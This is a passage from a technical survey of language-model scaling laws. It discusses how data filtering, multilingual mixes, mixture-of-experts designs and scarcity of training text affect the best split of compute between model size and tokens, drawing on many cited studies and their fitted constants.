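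Most developers train on web pages and have to choose which ones to keep. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that keeps the text most similar to questions from standard tests. The researchers compared it with no filtering and with established quality filters on two large collections of web text, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. For each of 11 datasets, they trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on up to 152 billion tokens.

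With the new filter, a model needed only about a fifth of the compute to match the test scores of a model trained on unfiltered text, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changed. Every method gave about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on both collections, with no clear trend as compute grew.

The fits for one collection show why. The table gives the floor and the exponent for tokens after the filter kept different shares of Nemotron-CC:

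| Share of text kept | L_inf | β |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 0.328 |
| Top 30% | 1.65 | 0.336 |
| Top 10% | 1.50 | 0.330 |
| Top 3% | 1.29 | 0.313 |

The loss floor falls by 0.40 because the researchers measured each loss on text like the training text, and the selected pages are easier to predict. The exponent changes by at most 0.023, well within its margin of error. The floor doesn't affect the best split of compute between model size and training tokens, so models trained on the most strictly selected pages can use the same ratio of tokens to parameters as models trained on all the pages.

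The ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter is still only about half the usual 20. The same laboratory found nearly the same ratio for very different selections of data, so differences between laboratories in tuning, architecture and tokenizer may matter more than the filter. A developer who used 20 where 11 was best would waste about 3% of the compute.

Larger compute budgets favored looser filtering. At 10^20 FLOP, keeping the top 3% of Nemotron-CC gave the best results, while at 10^23 the fitted curves put the optimum at the top 30%. The best share to keep grew with compute C as C^0.25 for Nemotron-CC and as C^0.14 for the other collection. Strict filtering also limits the supply of text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens, enough for a run with 11 tokens per parameter up to roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

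By contrast, in the earlier 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, an early model from the Chinese laboratory, the fitted allocation moved toward larger models when the training data improved. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* cites this as evidence that the best split depends on the source of the data. The formula gives this shift if better data lower B more than A. The filtering experiments show that data can improve a great deal without this shift, so a developer cannot conclude from better data alone that a larger model is best.

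### Text and images together

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on text and images together. In their main design, one transformer reads words and image patches as a single sequence. They fitted the law separately to the loss on plain text, on captioned images, and on web pages that mix text and images. The loss floor ranged from 1.57 for captioned images to 2.22 for plain text, but the exponent for the best model size was between 0.520 and 0.532 for all three.

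They also varied the training mix, with 76 models for each of four mixtures:

| Captions, mixed pages, plain text (%) | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Best ratio after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 40 | C^0.518 | C^0.486 | 7% lower |
| 45, 45, 10 | C^0.527 | C^0.474 | 11% lower |
| 30, 30, 40 | C^0.572 | C^0.428 | 28% lower |
| 20, 40, 40 | C^0.582 | C^0.423 | 31% lower |

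Shukor and colleagues suggest that when image tokens are common, longer training lowers the loss faster than a larger model does. The exponents in the table fit this explanation, but the pattern may be noise. When they refitted the law to 100 random resamples of their runs, the exponent for model size had a standard deviation of 0.088, while the values in the table span only 0.064. Even if the differences are real, the best ratios for two mixtures would differ by a factor of 2.4 after a thousandfold increase in compute, and choosing the wrong one would waste about 6% of the budget.

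Changing the architecture on the same data had a larger effect. In a mixture-of-experts version with eight experts, the best number of active parameters grew as C^0.36, compared with C^0.53 for the dense model.

### Checking a new dataset

A drift like the one in the law of Yang and colleagues would be expensive to miss. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, it would lower the best ratio by a factor of 35. Under the constants for ordinary text, a run that far from its optimum wastes about two-thirds of its compute. A developer who already has a law for the old data can look for such a shift with a few small runs:

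1. Ignore L_inf. A new floor changes the predicted loss, but it gives no reason to change the split.

2. Train two models on the new data at 10^21 FLOP, one at a quarter of the old best ratio and one at four times that ratio. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, these are a model with 5.6 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens and one with 1.4 billion trained on 120 billion. If the optimum has not moved, their losses should be almost identical. If the best ratio has doubled, the smaller model should win by about 0.03, which is six times the variation that Wan and colleagues saw between identical runs. Two models closer to the optimum would be a much weaker test.

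3. If the losses differ, add a third run between the two and find the new best ratio from the curve. Then refit only B, keeping A and the exponents. When the ratio has changed by a factor s, the new B is the old one times s^((α+β)/2), so a doubled ratio means a B about 28% higher.

4. Repeat the pair at 10^19 FLOP. If the best ratio has moved by the same factor at both budgets, that factor also applies to the large run. If the factors differ, the exponents have changed, and the developer has to refit the whole law with runs at several budgets.

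The two runs in step 2 take 0.2% as much compute as a 10^24 FLOP run, and the two in step 4 take 0.002%. Repeating the four runs on code could help settle the disagreement between the two code studies. From 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, the best ratio falls by a factor of 11 under Yang and colleagues' law but triples under Luo and colleagues' law.

The developer should tune the learning rate for each of these small runs. Losses are much lower on code than on ordinary text, so the differences in loss between runs are smaller too. For code, it is worth training one of the models twice first to see how much the loss varies from noise alone.

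## Multilingual training and the number of experts

Multilingual training is the best-studied case of an interaction between the mix of training text and the architecture. Adding languages to a run often raises the loss on the languages already in it, a pattern researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The rise is much smaller in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, so developers who train on many languages have an extra reason to add experts.

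### Why added languages can hurt

With a fixed number of tokens, every added language leaves less text for the others. If a run divides its tokens evenly, going from 12 languages to 50 cuts each language's tokens by a factor of 4.2. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, that raises the loss due to limited training by 69%. One set of weights also has to hold the vocabulary, grammar and facts of every language, which leaves less capacity for each. Transfer counteracts this, because what a model learns from one language often helps with another.

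In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 30 languages. When they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages rose once English made up more than about 40% of the text. When they kept 90 billion tokens for the other languages and added English on top, even a 60% share of English did not harm them. They then fixed English at 40 billion tokens in a 3-billion-parameter model and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. The English loss was 2.678 at both 25 and 400 languages. This was a mild test because they sampled languages in proportion to the available text, so the rarer ones made up little of the training data. When they gave rare languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

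*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a limit in the model itself, for the narrow task of rewriting informal spellings in standard form. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40% even though each language added its own data, and by 52% when the researchers capped the total amount of data.

Text quality also matters. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI trained 3-billion-parameter models on English paired with one other language. Better-filtered English improved test scores in 12 of 13 other languages, and the average gain was 3.9%. The company attributes much of the curse of multilinguality to poor data instead of limited capacity. These experiments are good evidence that cleaner text improves transfer, but they used one model size and two languages at a time, so they reveal little about how large a model 50 languages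 need. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Its experiments still found the curse in trained models, though the strength varied with the data, the compute and the test.

### How much more compute extra languages need

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, more than 400 training languages and 48 test languages. Their law keeps the usual form but replaces the token count D with an effective one, D_eff:

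D_eff = D_t + τ_1 × D_1 + τ_2 × D_2 + τ_3 × D_3 + τ_other × D_other

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, the one whose loss the law predicts. The next three terms cover the languages that appear most often alongside it in the training mixes, and the last term covers all other languages. Each weight τ is how much a token in another language helps compared with one in the target language, so with a weight of 0.1, ten such tokens help as much as one target-language token. In all the counts, repeated text adds less than new text.

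This law explained 89% of the variation in loss on the largest models, which the team left out of the fit. A version that counted only the target language's tokens did worse than guessing the average. The three separate transfer weights helped most on new mixes of languages, where they raised the share of variation explained from 66% to 82%.

The team also measured transfer between pairs of languages. It trained 2-billion-parameter models on 42 billion tokens of one language, then counted how many tokens a half-and-half mix with a second language needed to reach the same loss on the first:

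score = 2 − (tokens needed with the mix) / (tokens needed with one language)

A score of zero means the second language made no difference, since the mix has to be twice as long to contain the same amount of the first. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Languages that share both a family and a script tended to help each other about equally, but for other pairs, help in one direction was a poor predictor of help in the other. Most of the 1,444 scores are estimates from fine-tuning runs that used less compute, and these estimates matched the direct measurements well where both were available. Languages interfered with each other less in larger models.

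For the number of languages itself, K, Longpre and colleagues trained on mixes of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and fitted a second law:

L = L_inf + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D_t^β

They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the loss due to size by 8%, but lowers the loss due to limited training by 3% if the number of tokens per language stays the same. The table below shows how much a developer needs to multiply each quantity to keep the loss constant with the least compute. The paper gives the middle row, and the other two are calculated from the same formulas.

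| Number of languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 0.83 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 times as many | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 0.69 times | 3.8 times |
| 12.5 times as many (4 to 50) | 1.8 times | 6.3 times | 0.50 times | 11.6 times |

Most of the extra compute goes to tokens, and the total grows almost in proportion to the number of languages. If the budget is fixed instead, D_t becomes D/K, and the earlier derivation gives a best model size that changes as K^((φ−ψ−β)/(α+β)). The table implies an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.15, so this exponent is very close to zero. More languages would then raise the loss without changing the best split, because sharing parameters among more languages favors a larger model, having less text per language favors more tokens, and the two effects cancel out.

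That balance is sensitive to the exponents. In the team's fits to single languages, parameters and tokens have equal exponents. If both were 0.41, the value for English, the best model for four times as many languages would be about a third smaller.

### Choosing each language's share

When Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of K, they gave every language in a mix the same share. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the best shares using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the players by averaging what each one adds to every possible group. Here the players are languages, and the result is the drop in loss on a target language. An exact calculation for seven languages requires training 127 models, one for each possible group. The team found that a single run can give a close approximation if they track,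 at every step, how much the update from each language's text lowers the target's loss.

Their law for target language j is

L_j = (L_inf + A/N^α + B/D^β) × Θ_j^(−γ)

Θ_j is the sum, over all training languages, of each language's share of the tokens times its strength of transfer to j. The team takes the transfer strengths from a 50-million-parameter model and reuses them for larger ones. They hardly changed between 50 million and 243 million parameters. A developer can then search for the shares that give the lowest total loss, giving more weight to some languages if needed.

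To test the shares, the team trained 243-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in ten languages:

| How the shares were chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 2.411 |
| Equal shares | 2.444 |
| ATLAS | 2.535 |
| Proportions in FineWeb-2, a web collection (81% English) | 2.713 |

The best mix gave English 26% and Chinese 20%, but French and Spanish only 1.5% each, presumably because the model learns much of what it needs for them from other European languages. Giving every language an equal share came second, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a lopsided mix.

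In this formula, the language mix multiplies everything in the brackets, so the best split between N and D for any one target language is the same for every mix. This is an assumption of the law that the experiments did not test. The law also has no term for experts.

### A law with languages and experts

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models with every combination of four active sizes (93, 190, 349 and 590 million parameters), four expert counts (1, 4, 16 and 32) and four language counts (1, 12, 50 and 200), 64 in all. As in the experiments of Ludziejewski and colleagues, one expert means a dense model, and each token uses only one full-sized expert. The longest runs used 8 to 32 billion tokens, depending on model size. The team also finished shorter versions of each run, for a total of 400 trained models and 26,300 loss measurements,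 one for each language in each model.

A language's share of the tokens was proportional to the amount of its available text raised to the power 0.3, which favors languages with less text. English made up 19% of the tokens with 12 languages and 5.7% with 200. To compare languages fairly, the team adjusted each loss by subtracting the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency in that language. This does not change the differences between two models on the same language.

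The law for language t is

L_t = L_inf,t + A_t × E^δ × K^φ / N_act^α(E,K) + B_t × E^ω × K^ψ × N_act^ζ / D_t^β(E)

| Part | What it represents |
|---|---|
| L_inf,t, A_t, B_t | Three constants for each language, which set its floor and the size of its two extra losses |
| E^δ and E^ω | The effect of the number of experts on each extra loss, as in the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues |
| K^φ and K^ψ | The effect of the number of languages on each extra loss, as in the law of Longpre and colleagues |
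| α(E,K) | The exponent for active parameters, which changes with the logarithm of the number of experts and, above 12 languages, with the logarithm of the number of languages |
| β(E) | The exponent for tokens, which changes with the logarithm of the number of experts |
| N_act^ζ | A link between the two extra losses, so that more text can be worth more or less to a larger model |
| D_t | Tokens in language t, with repeated text at a discount |

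Dag and colleagues checked the law by leaving out, in turn, the largest models, the 32-expert models and the 200-language models. Its typical error was 0.033, 28% lower than that of the joint law refitted with tokens per language. This error is still larger than some of the effects in the study, so the measured losses are better evidence for those effects than the law is.

### What 32 experts change

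To isolate the competition for parameters, the team compared losses on the 12 shared languages after the models had seen equal amounts of text in each one. A 200-language run has to process 3.4 times as many tokens in total to reach that point. The table gives the average rise in loss on the shared languages, and negative values mean that the broader mix lowered the loss.

| Experts | 1 to 12 languages | 12 to 50 | 50 to 200 | 12 to 200 |
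|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.1075 | 0.0233 | 0.0359 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0485 | 0.0212 | 0.0188 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0498 | 0.0074 | −0.0017 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0420 | −0.0032 | −0.0046 | 0.0135 |

The penalty for going from 12 to 200 languages is 0.0796 for a dense model and 0.0135 for a 32-expert model, a reduction of 83%. The team repeated the comparison at 190 million active parameters with three random seeds and got reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%. Two other sets of 12 languages gave reductions of 77% and 93%. The evidence that experts reduce the penalty is therefore solid, but the small penalty that remains with 32 experts is no larger than the differences between seeds.

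The penalty also depends on the length of training. In models with 190 million active parameters and 16 or 32 experts, the 200-language mix improved results on the shared languages after 2 billion tokens but worsened them from 4 billion on. Early in a run, the model has seen little text in any language, so transfer between languages helps more than the loss of parameters to other languages hurts. In the largest models with 32 experts, the broader mix began to hurt only after about 2.7 times as much compute.

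The benefit of adding experts follows the same pattern. At 590 million active parameters and 4 billion total tokens, going from 1 to 32 experts lowered the loss by about the same amount with 12 languages (0.168) as with 200 (0.162). At 32 billion tokens, it lowered the loss by 0.110 with 12 languages and 0.196 with 200, so a short pilot run would not have shown the interaction between the number of experts and the number of languages.

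The team found no consistent link between the lower penalty and language-specific routing, so the experts may help simply by providing more storage. The number of experts does not have to grow in proportion to the number of languages. *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs* (2026) added experts to a model after pre-training to teach it new languages. Three trainable experts were enough for five languages. With the number of experts fixed at four, the number of new languages could grow from three to eight without noticeable harm to the first three.

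### Under a limit on stored weights

Extra experts take memory, and the joint law already showed that under a memory limit, larger budgets favor fewer experts and more active parameters. More languages delay that switch. With a limit of 0.4 billion total parameters, the choice in the measured runs was between 93 million active parameters with 16 experts and 190 million with 4 experts. The second design overtook the first at these budgets:

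| Languages in the mix | Compute at the switch (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.70 × 10^18 |
| 50 | 2.56 × 10^18 |
| 200 | 2.75 × 10^18 |

With 200 languages, the 4-expert design overtook the 16-expert design at 1.62 times as much compute as with 12. At 2 × 10^18 FLOP, the 4-expert design was ahead by 0.011 with 12 languages, and the 16-expert design was ahead by 0.018 with 200.

Both designs store about 380 million parameters, so storage cannot explain the delay. The 16-expert design uses half as much compute per token, so it can train on about 3.6 billion tokens within that budget, compared with 1.8 billion for the other design. The extra text is more valuable with 200 languages because each language gets only a small part of the tokens.

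With a higher limit on total parameters, a large number of experts remains best up to larger compute budgets. With 0.7 or 2.2 billion total parameters, 32 experts were best at every budget tested. At 5.1 billion, the fitted law predicts that the best number drops from 32 to 16 at 2.7 times as much compute for 200 languages as for one, but the predicted switch for 200 languages lies beyond the measured runs.

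All these budgets are calculated as 6 × N_act × D, which differs from the actual compute and GPU time. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts needed 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as dense models of the same active size trained on the same tokens, though the team had not tuned its software for speed. The team also includes the embedding in N_act, which overstates the compute of the 93-million-parameter models by about half and of the 190-million-parameter models by about a third. These errors move the switch points but should largely cancel out in the factor of 1.62, because it compares the same two designs.

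### When the average recovers but most languages do not

A developer who adds languages may want to train longer until the original ones are as good as before. Dag and colleagues started with a model trained on 50 languages with 2 × 10^18 FLOP, 190 million active parameters and 32 experts, and expanded the mix to 200 languages:

| Goal for the original 50 languages | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Same number of tokens in each language | 1.75 times |
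| Same average loss | 1.92 times |
| No language worse than before | 2.32 times |

When the average was back at its old level, only 18 of the 50 original languages were at least as good as before, and their larger gains offset the losses in the other 32. By then, each original language had received about 10% more text than in the first run. Keeping all 50 at least as good as before took about 33% more text for each, although 2.32 times is only the smallest budget that worked among the available runs.

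The result roughly agrees with that of Longpre and colleagues, whose law requires 3.8 times the compute when the number of languages quadruples. If languages had equal shares of the tokens, keeping each language's tokens constant would take four times the compute. Their figure is 4% below this constant-token level, and the average-loss figure here is 10% above it. The totals differ mainly because the 150 added languages had small shares in this study.

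### Where the law breaks down

The largest run in the grid used about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. To test the law beyond the grid, the team used about four times that compute to train one model with 1.15 billion active and 21.2 billion total parameters on 200 languages. The typical error rose from 0.033 to 0.173, more than twice the full penalty for moving a dense model from 12 to 200 languages. Without the discount for repeated text, the error was 0.316. In a related version of the law that also lacked the discount, 95% of the squared error came from the 137 languages whose available text was used more than four times in training.

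The law misses by this much at four times the compute, so it cannot be used to size a run at 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly 9,000 times larger than anything in the grid. The architecture also differs from that of most large MoE models, because no model in this study sent a token to more than one expert.

### Code, prose and other mixtures

A mix of code and ordinary text is the closest counterpart to a pair of languages. The factor for the number of languages does not apply to this mix, because it has two abundant kinds of text rather than 200 languages, most with little text. The effect of model size may not apply either. Interference between languages shrinks as models grow, but in the fits of Luo and colleagues, ordinary text helped only very small code models.

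The method of counting does carry over, so a scaling law for a mixture should count each kind of text separately and give tokens of the other kind a measured weight. Measuring the transfer score takes only two runs. If a model needs 100 billion tokens of pure code to reach some loss on code, and 180 billion tokens of a half-and-half mix of code and prose to reach the same loss, the score is 0.2, which means the prose helps on net. The lesson about averages also holds for any mixture, so a developer adding code to a prose model should set a maximum loss for each kind of text.

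Four runs can test whether a data mix favors more experts. A dense model and an MoE with the same active size are each trained on code alone and on the mix, with the same number of code tokens in every run. If mixing raises the loss on code by less in the MoE, the mix favors more experts. The runs should be long enough for competition to outweigh transfer, and several seeds are worth running, since one seed in the language study gave a reduction of 66% and another 84%. The 101 runs in the main part of that study took about 5,900 GPU-hours, so the test needs little compute compared with a large training run.

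## What to do when fresh text runs short

The formulas for the best split assume that a developer can always get more tokens. When new text runs out, the developer has to put any compute beyond the usual optimum into a larger model, repeated passes over the same text, rewritten text, or more work on each token, as in the looped designs.

Suppose a developer has 10^24 FLOP but only 500 billion tokens of suitable text. With unlimited text, the best dense model for that budget would have 96 billion parameters and train on 1.74 trillion tokens, 3.5 times what is available. If the model reads the available text only once, it needs 333 billion parameters to use the whole budget. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, its predicted loss is 1.974, against 1.960 with unlimited text. Given enough text, a balanced run could reach 1.974 with about 40% less compute.

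### Effective data

Reading the text again is the simplest alternative, but a repeated token teaches the model less than a new one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much less by training about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens. They replaced D in the loss law with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

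D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. When R is small, D_eff, the effective amount of data, is close to the number of tokens processed. D_eff cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique text, however many passes the model makes.

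The table applies this formula to the example. Every run uses 10^24 FLOP and the same 500 billion unique tokens.

| Passes | Parameters | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 billion | 0.5 trillion | 0.50 trillion | 1.974 |
| 2 | 167 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.98 trillion | 1.963 |
| 3 | 111 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.44 trillion | 1.961 |
| 4 | 83 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1.86 trillion | 1.962 |
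| 16 | 21 billion | 8.0 trillion | 5.24 trillion | 1.988 |

Training for three passes over the same text brings the loss almost back to the level for unlimited text and wastes only about 5% of the compute. Direct measurements also suggest that a few passes do little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. More passes kept helping up to about 16, but some runs with many more passes got worse partway through training.

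R* is much less certain than this suggests. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to models trained on the same web collection, C4, and got an R* of 4.4 for dense models. With that value, three extra passes are worth 2.2 passes of fresh text instead of 2.7.

### What repetition and paraphrasing can add

One reason for the disagreement may be that R* is not a constant. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let it depend on the model and the amount of text. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion derived tokens, which came from repeating the fresh text or paraphrasing it. Their law is

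L = L_inf + A/N^α + B/(U + η × X)^β

X is the number of derived tokens, and η is their efficiency, the worth of one derived token as a fraction of a fresh one. With R now standing for X/U, the formula for η is

η = (R*/R) × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

If R* were constant, this would be Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Both fitted exponents are negative, so derived text is less useful to larger models and to models that already have plenty of fresh text. For repetition, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41, while for paraphrasing they are −1.52 and −1.30, so the value of paraphrased text falls much faster. At a fixed ratio of fresh tokens to parameters, doubling the number of parameters lowers R* by about 25% for repetition and 59% for paraphrasing.

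Because effective data has a ceiling, the law also predicts a floor, the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach on a fixed text with unlimited compute:

L_floor = L_inf + A/N^α + B/[U × (1 + R*)]^β

These floors come from the published constants at 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The last row is an extrapolation to a model more than ten times the size of the largest one in the study.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | R*, repetition | R*, paraphrasing | Loss after one pass | Floor, repetition | Floor, paraphrasing |
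|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.6 billion | 14 | 35 | 5.44 | 3.70 | 3.45 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 0.7 | 2.71 | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

Paraphrasing works better than repeating the original text for very small models, but repetition is better above roughly 190 million parameters, and by 7 billion parameters paraphrasing adds almost nothing. The paraphrases came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a better model might produce more useful text. Qin and colleagues also didn't count the compute used to generate the paraphrases. Generating one token takes about 3.4 billion FLOP (2 × 1.7 billion), while training a 600-million-parameter model on it takes 3.6 billion. Including generation would nearly double the compute at that size and raise it about twentyfold at 30 million parameters. A developer can spread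 this extra compute over several models trained on the same paraphrases.

To test the law, the team fitted it to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted losses for models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, or 0.2 on a loss of 2.5. That is as large as the gap between the two floors at 600 million parameters, so the direction of the trend is more certain than the value of any one floor.

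In the 10^24 FLOP example, R* would be below 1, and the law predicts that one and two passes would do equally well and three slightly worse. This is a very long extrapolation. Qin and colleagues conclude that the common rule of four passes suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with a normal amount of text, though their rounded constants give five or six passes at that size.

### When repetition starts to hurt

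Effective data never falls, so neither formula allows for overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as fully useful but add a penalty:

L = L_inf + A/N^α + B/[U × (1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes over the data and with the number of parameters per unique token. In a more flexible version, it grows more than proportionally with both. Under this version, once compute exceeds a threshold, it is better to use fewer passes and a larger model.

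The team tested this by training the model that each of three laws prescribed. The cells show parameters, passes over the data and final loss, which is the natural logarithm of the published perplexity.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Law without repetition | Law of Muennighoff and colleagues | Law with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280 million, 12 passes, 3.231 | 500 million, 7 passes, 3.174 | 700 million, 5 passes, 3.131 |
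| 500 million | 10^19 | 390 million, 8 passes, 2.942 | 550 million, 6 passes, 2.926 | 700 million, 5 passes, 2.917 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700 million, 10 passes, 3.017 | 950 million, 7 passes, 2.962 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes, 2.875 |

In the last two rows, doubling the compute made the models worse under the first two laws and better under the law with the penalty.

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace this to the 2023 study's use of constants from DeepMind's runs, which explain only 71% of the variation in the study's single-pass losses. Constants refitted to the study's own runs explain 98.9%. The original fit also discounted parameters beyond the usual optimum. That discount nearly disappears after refitting, so the table for the 10^24 FLOP example omits it.

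Some evidence for the other side remains after refitting. At 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 27% fewer parameters than the ordinary law prescribes, and it reached a lower loss. That run used hundreds of times the compute of the later tests and had several unique tokens per parameter, whereas the models in the last column of the table had fewer than one. The penalty depends on the ratio of unique tokens to parameters, so both results could be right. The best number of passes for a large run with a mild shortage is still unsettled.

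Developers can also reduce the overfitting itself. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. Raising its strength from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the fitted penalty P by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the best plan under strong decay was a 1-billion-parameter model with six passes, which reached a loss of 3.013. The best plan under the usual setting was a 3-billion-parameter model with two passes, which reached 3.141. Strong decay raises the loss when the model reads each token only once, so for that amount of text it lowers the loss only above about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

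### A scarce subject in a plentiful mix

Often only part of the mix is short. There may be plenty of English web text but only a little Swahili or mathematics. The developer then has to choose the share of training, h, that goes to the scarce text, and this share determines how many times the model reads it:

passes = h × (total tokens) / (unique scarce tokens)

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained models with 101 million to 805 million parameters in more than 2,000 runs. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia or the best-rated web pages. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose to 15 or 20 as training went on. The best share of scarce text in the training mix varied far more. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model,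 which trained on about 10 billion tokens, and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model, which trained on about 54 billion. Both shares amount to around 20 passes over the German text.

Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the rule of four passes for text from a single source and suggest that the plentiful text keeps the model from overfitting. Earlier results narrow the contrast, because four passes is only roughly how long repeated text works almost as well as fresh text, and Muennighoff and colleagues saw gains up to about 16. The protection from overfitting may also depend on the subject. Jha and colleagues mixed fresh web text with repeated scientific papers or repeated code. The web text reduced the harm from repeating the papers, but the loss on code rose with repetition in the same way whatever the proportions of the mix.

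The law in the Apple study uses the same kind of effective data for the scarce text and adds the plentiful text at full value:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D_scarce

L = L_inf + A/D_eff^α + γ × h

D_scarce is the effective amount of scarce text after discounting repeats, τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a plentiful one, and γ × h is a penalty that grows with the share. For each model size, the team fitted the law to the first half of the training steps and used it to predict the second half.

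Sedova and colleagues then measured how many training tokens a developer would waste by using the share a law recommends instead of the best share. The median waste was 26% with this law, 47% with one that treats both kinds of text alike, and 88% with one that counts repeated tokens as new. Even with the best law, the waste exceeded 76% in a tenth of cases, so a few short runs with different shares are still worthwhile.

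Developers who filter their text can also loosen the filter. After 30 billion training tokens, a target set made of the top 10% of web pages gave a loss of 2.33, while the top 1%, which the model had to repeat far more often, gave 2.80. Jha and colleagues similarly found that one pass over a raw web collection gave a better model than 32 passes over the 2.4% of it that a strict filter kept, though they expect a moderate filter to beat both.

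### Does sparsity ease a shortage?

A shortage of text should hurt an MoE model more than a dense one, because an MoE model usually does best with more tokens per active parameter. This is an argument against adding experts when text runs short, even though the extra capacity seems to need no extra text.

That objection confuses the number of tokens a design would ideally use with how well it does on the tokens available. The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues shows the difference at 10^20 FLOP. Suppose the developer has 10 billion tokens and reads them once:

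| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | 2.58 |
| 32 experts, same text | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | 2.49 |
| 32 experts, enough text | 0.67 billion | 25 billion | 2.47 |

The shortage worsens the 32-expert model's result by 0.02, but it still beats the dense model by 0.09. Very small models can be an exception. In *Slicing and Dicing*, a 2026 study, MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones at 20 tokens per active parameter, but better once they had 20 times as much text.

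MoE models can lose their advantage over dense models when the text repeats. Jha and colleagues compared dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, all trained on the same total number of tokens. Repetition slightly hurt dense models at 8 passes over the text and clearly hurt MoE models at 4. The MoE models stayed ahead up to 16 passes and fell behind at 32. Models with more total parameters were hurt more. Repetition hurt a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it hurt MoE models with 80 million active and 158 million to 244 million total parameters.

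The router may be part of the reason. Its choices settle early, and by the end of training more than 95% of tokens kept the same top expert from one saved copy of the model to the next. Each expert therefore trains on nearly the same small part of the text on every pass. Dropout, which sets random parts of the model's internal numbers to zero during training, greatly reduced the overfitting without making the router's choices less stable, so Jha and colleagues attribute the overfitting more to what the experts learn. With strong enough dropout, MoE models beat dense ones even at 64 passes, though no method matched fresh text. Strong dropout hurts performance when there is little repetition.

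Comparing MoE and dense models with equal active parameters gives the MoE model extra memory. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) instead matched total parameters, compute and unique text. Among models with 2 billion total parameters, the best had about 20% of its weights active. It beat a dense model that used the same compute, but it also trained on 4.6 times as many tokens because each token took fewer FLOP. To equalize the text, they trained MoE models with 3 billion and 7 billion total parameters on the dense model's tokens for 1.7 to 8.3 passes. Repetition raised the MoE models' loss only slightly, and the best of them still beat the dense models.

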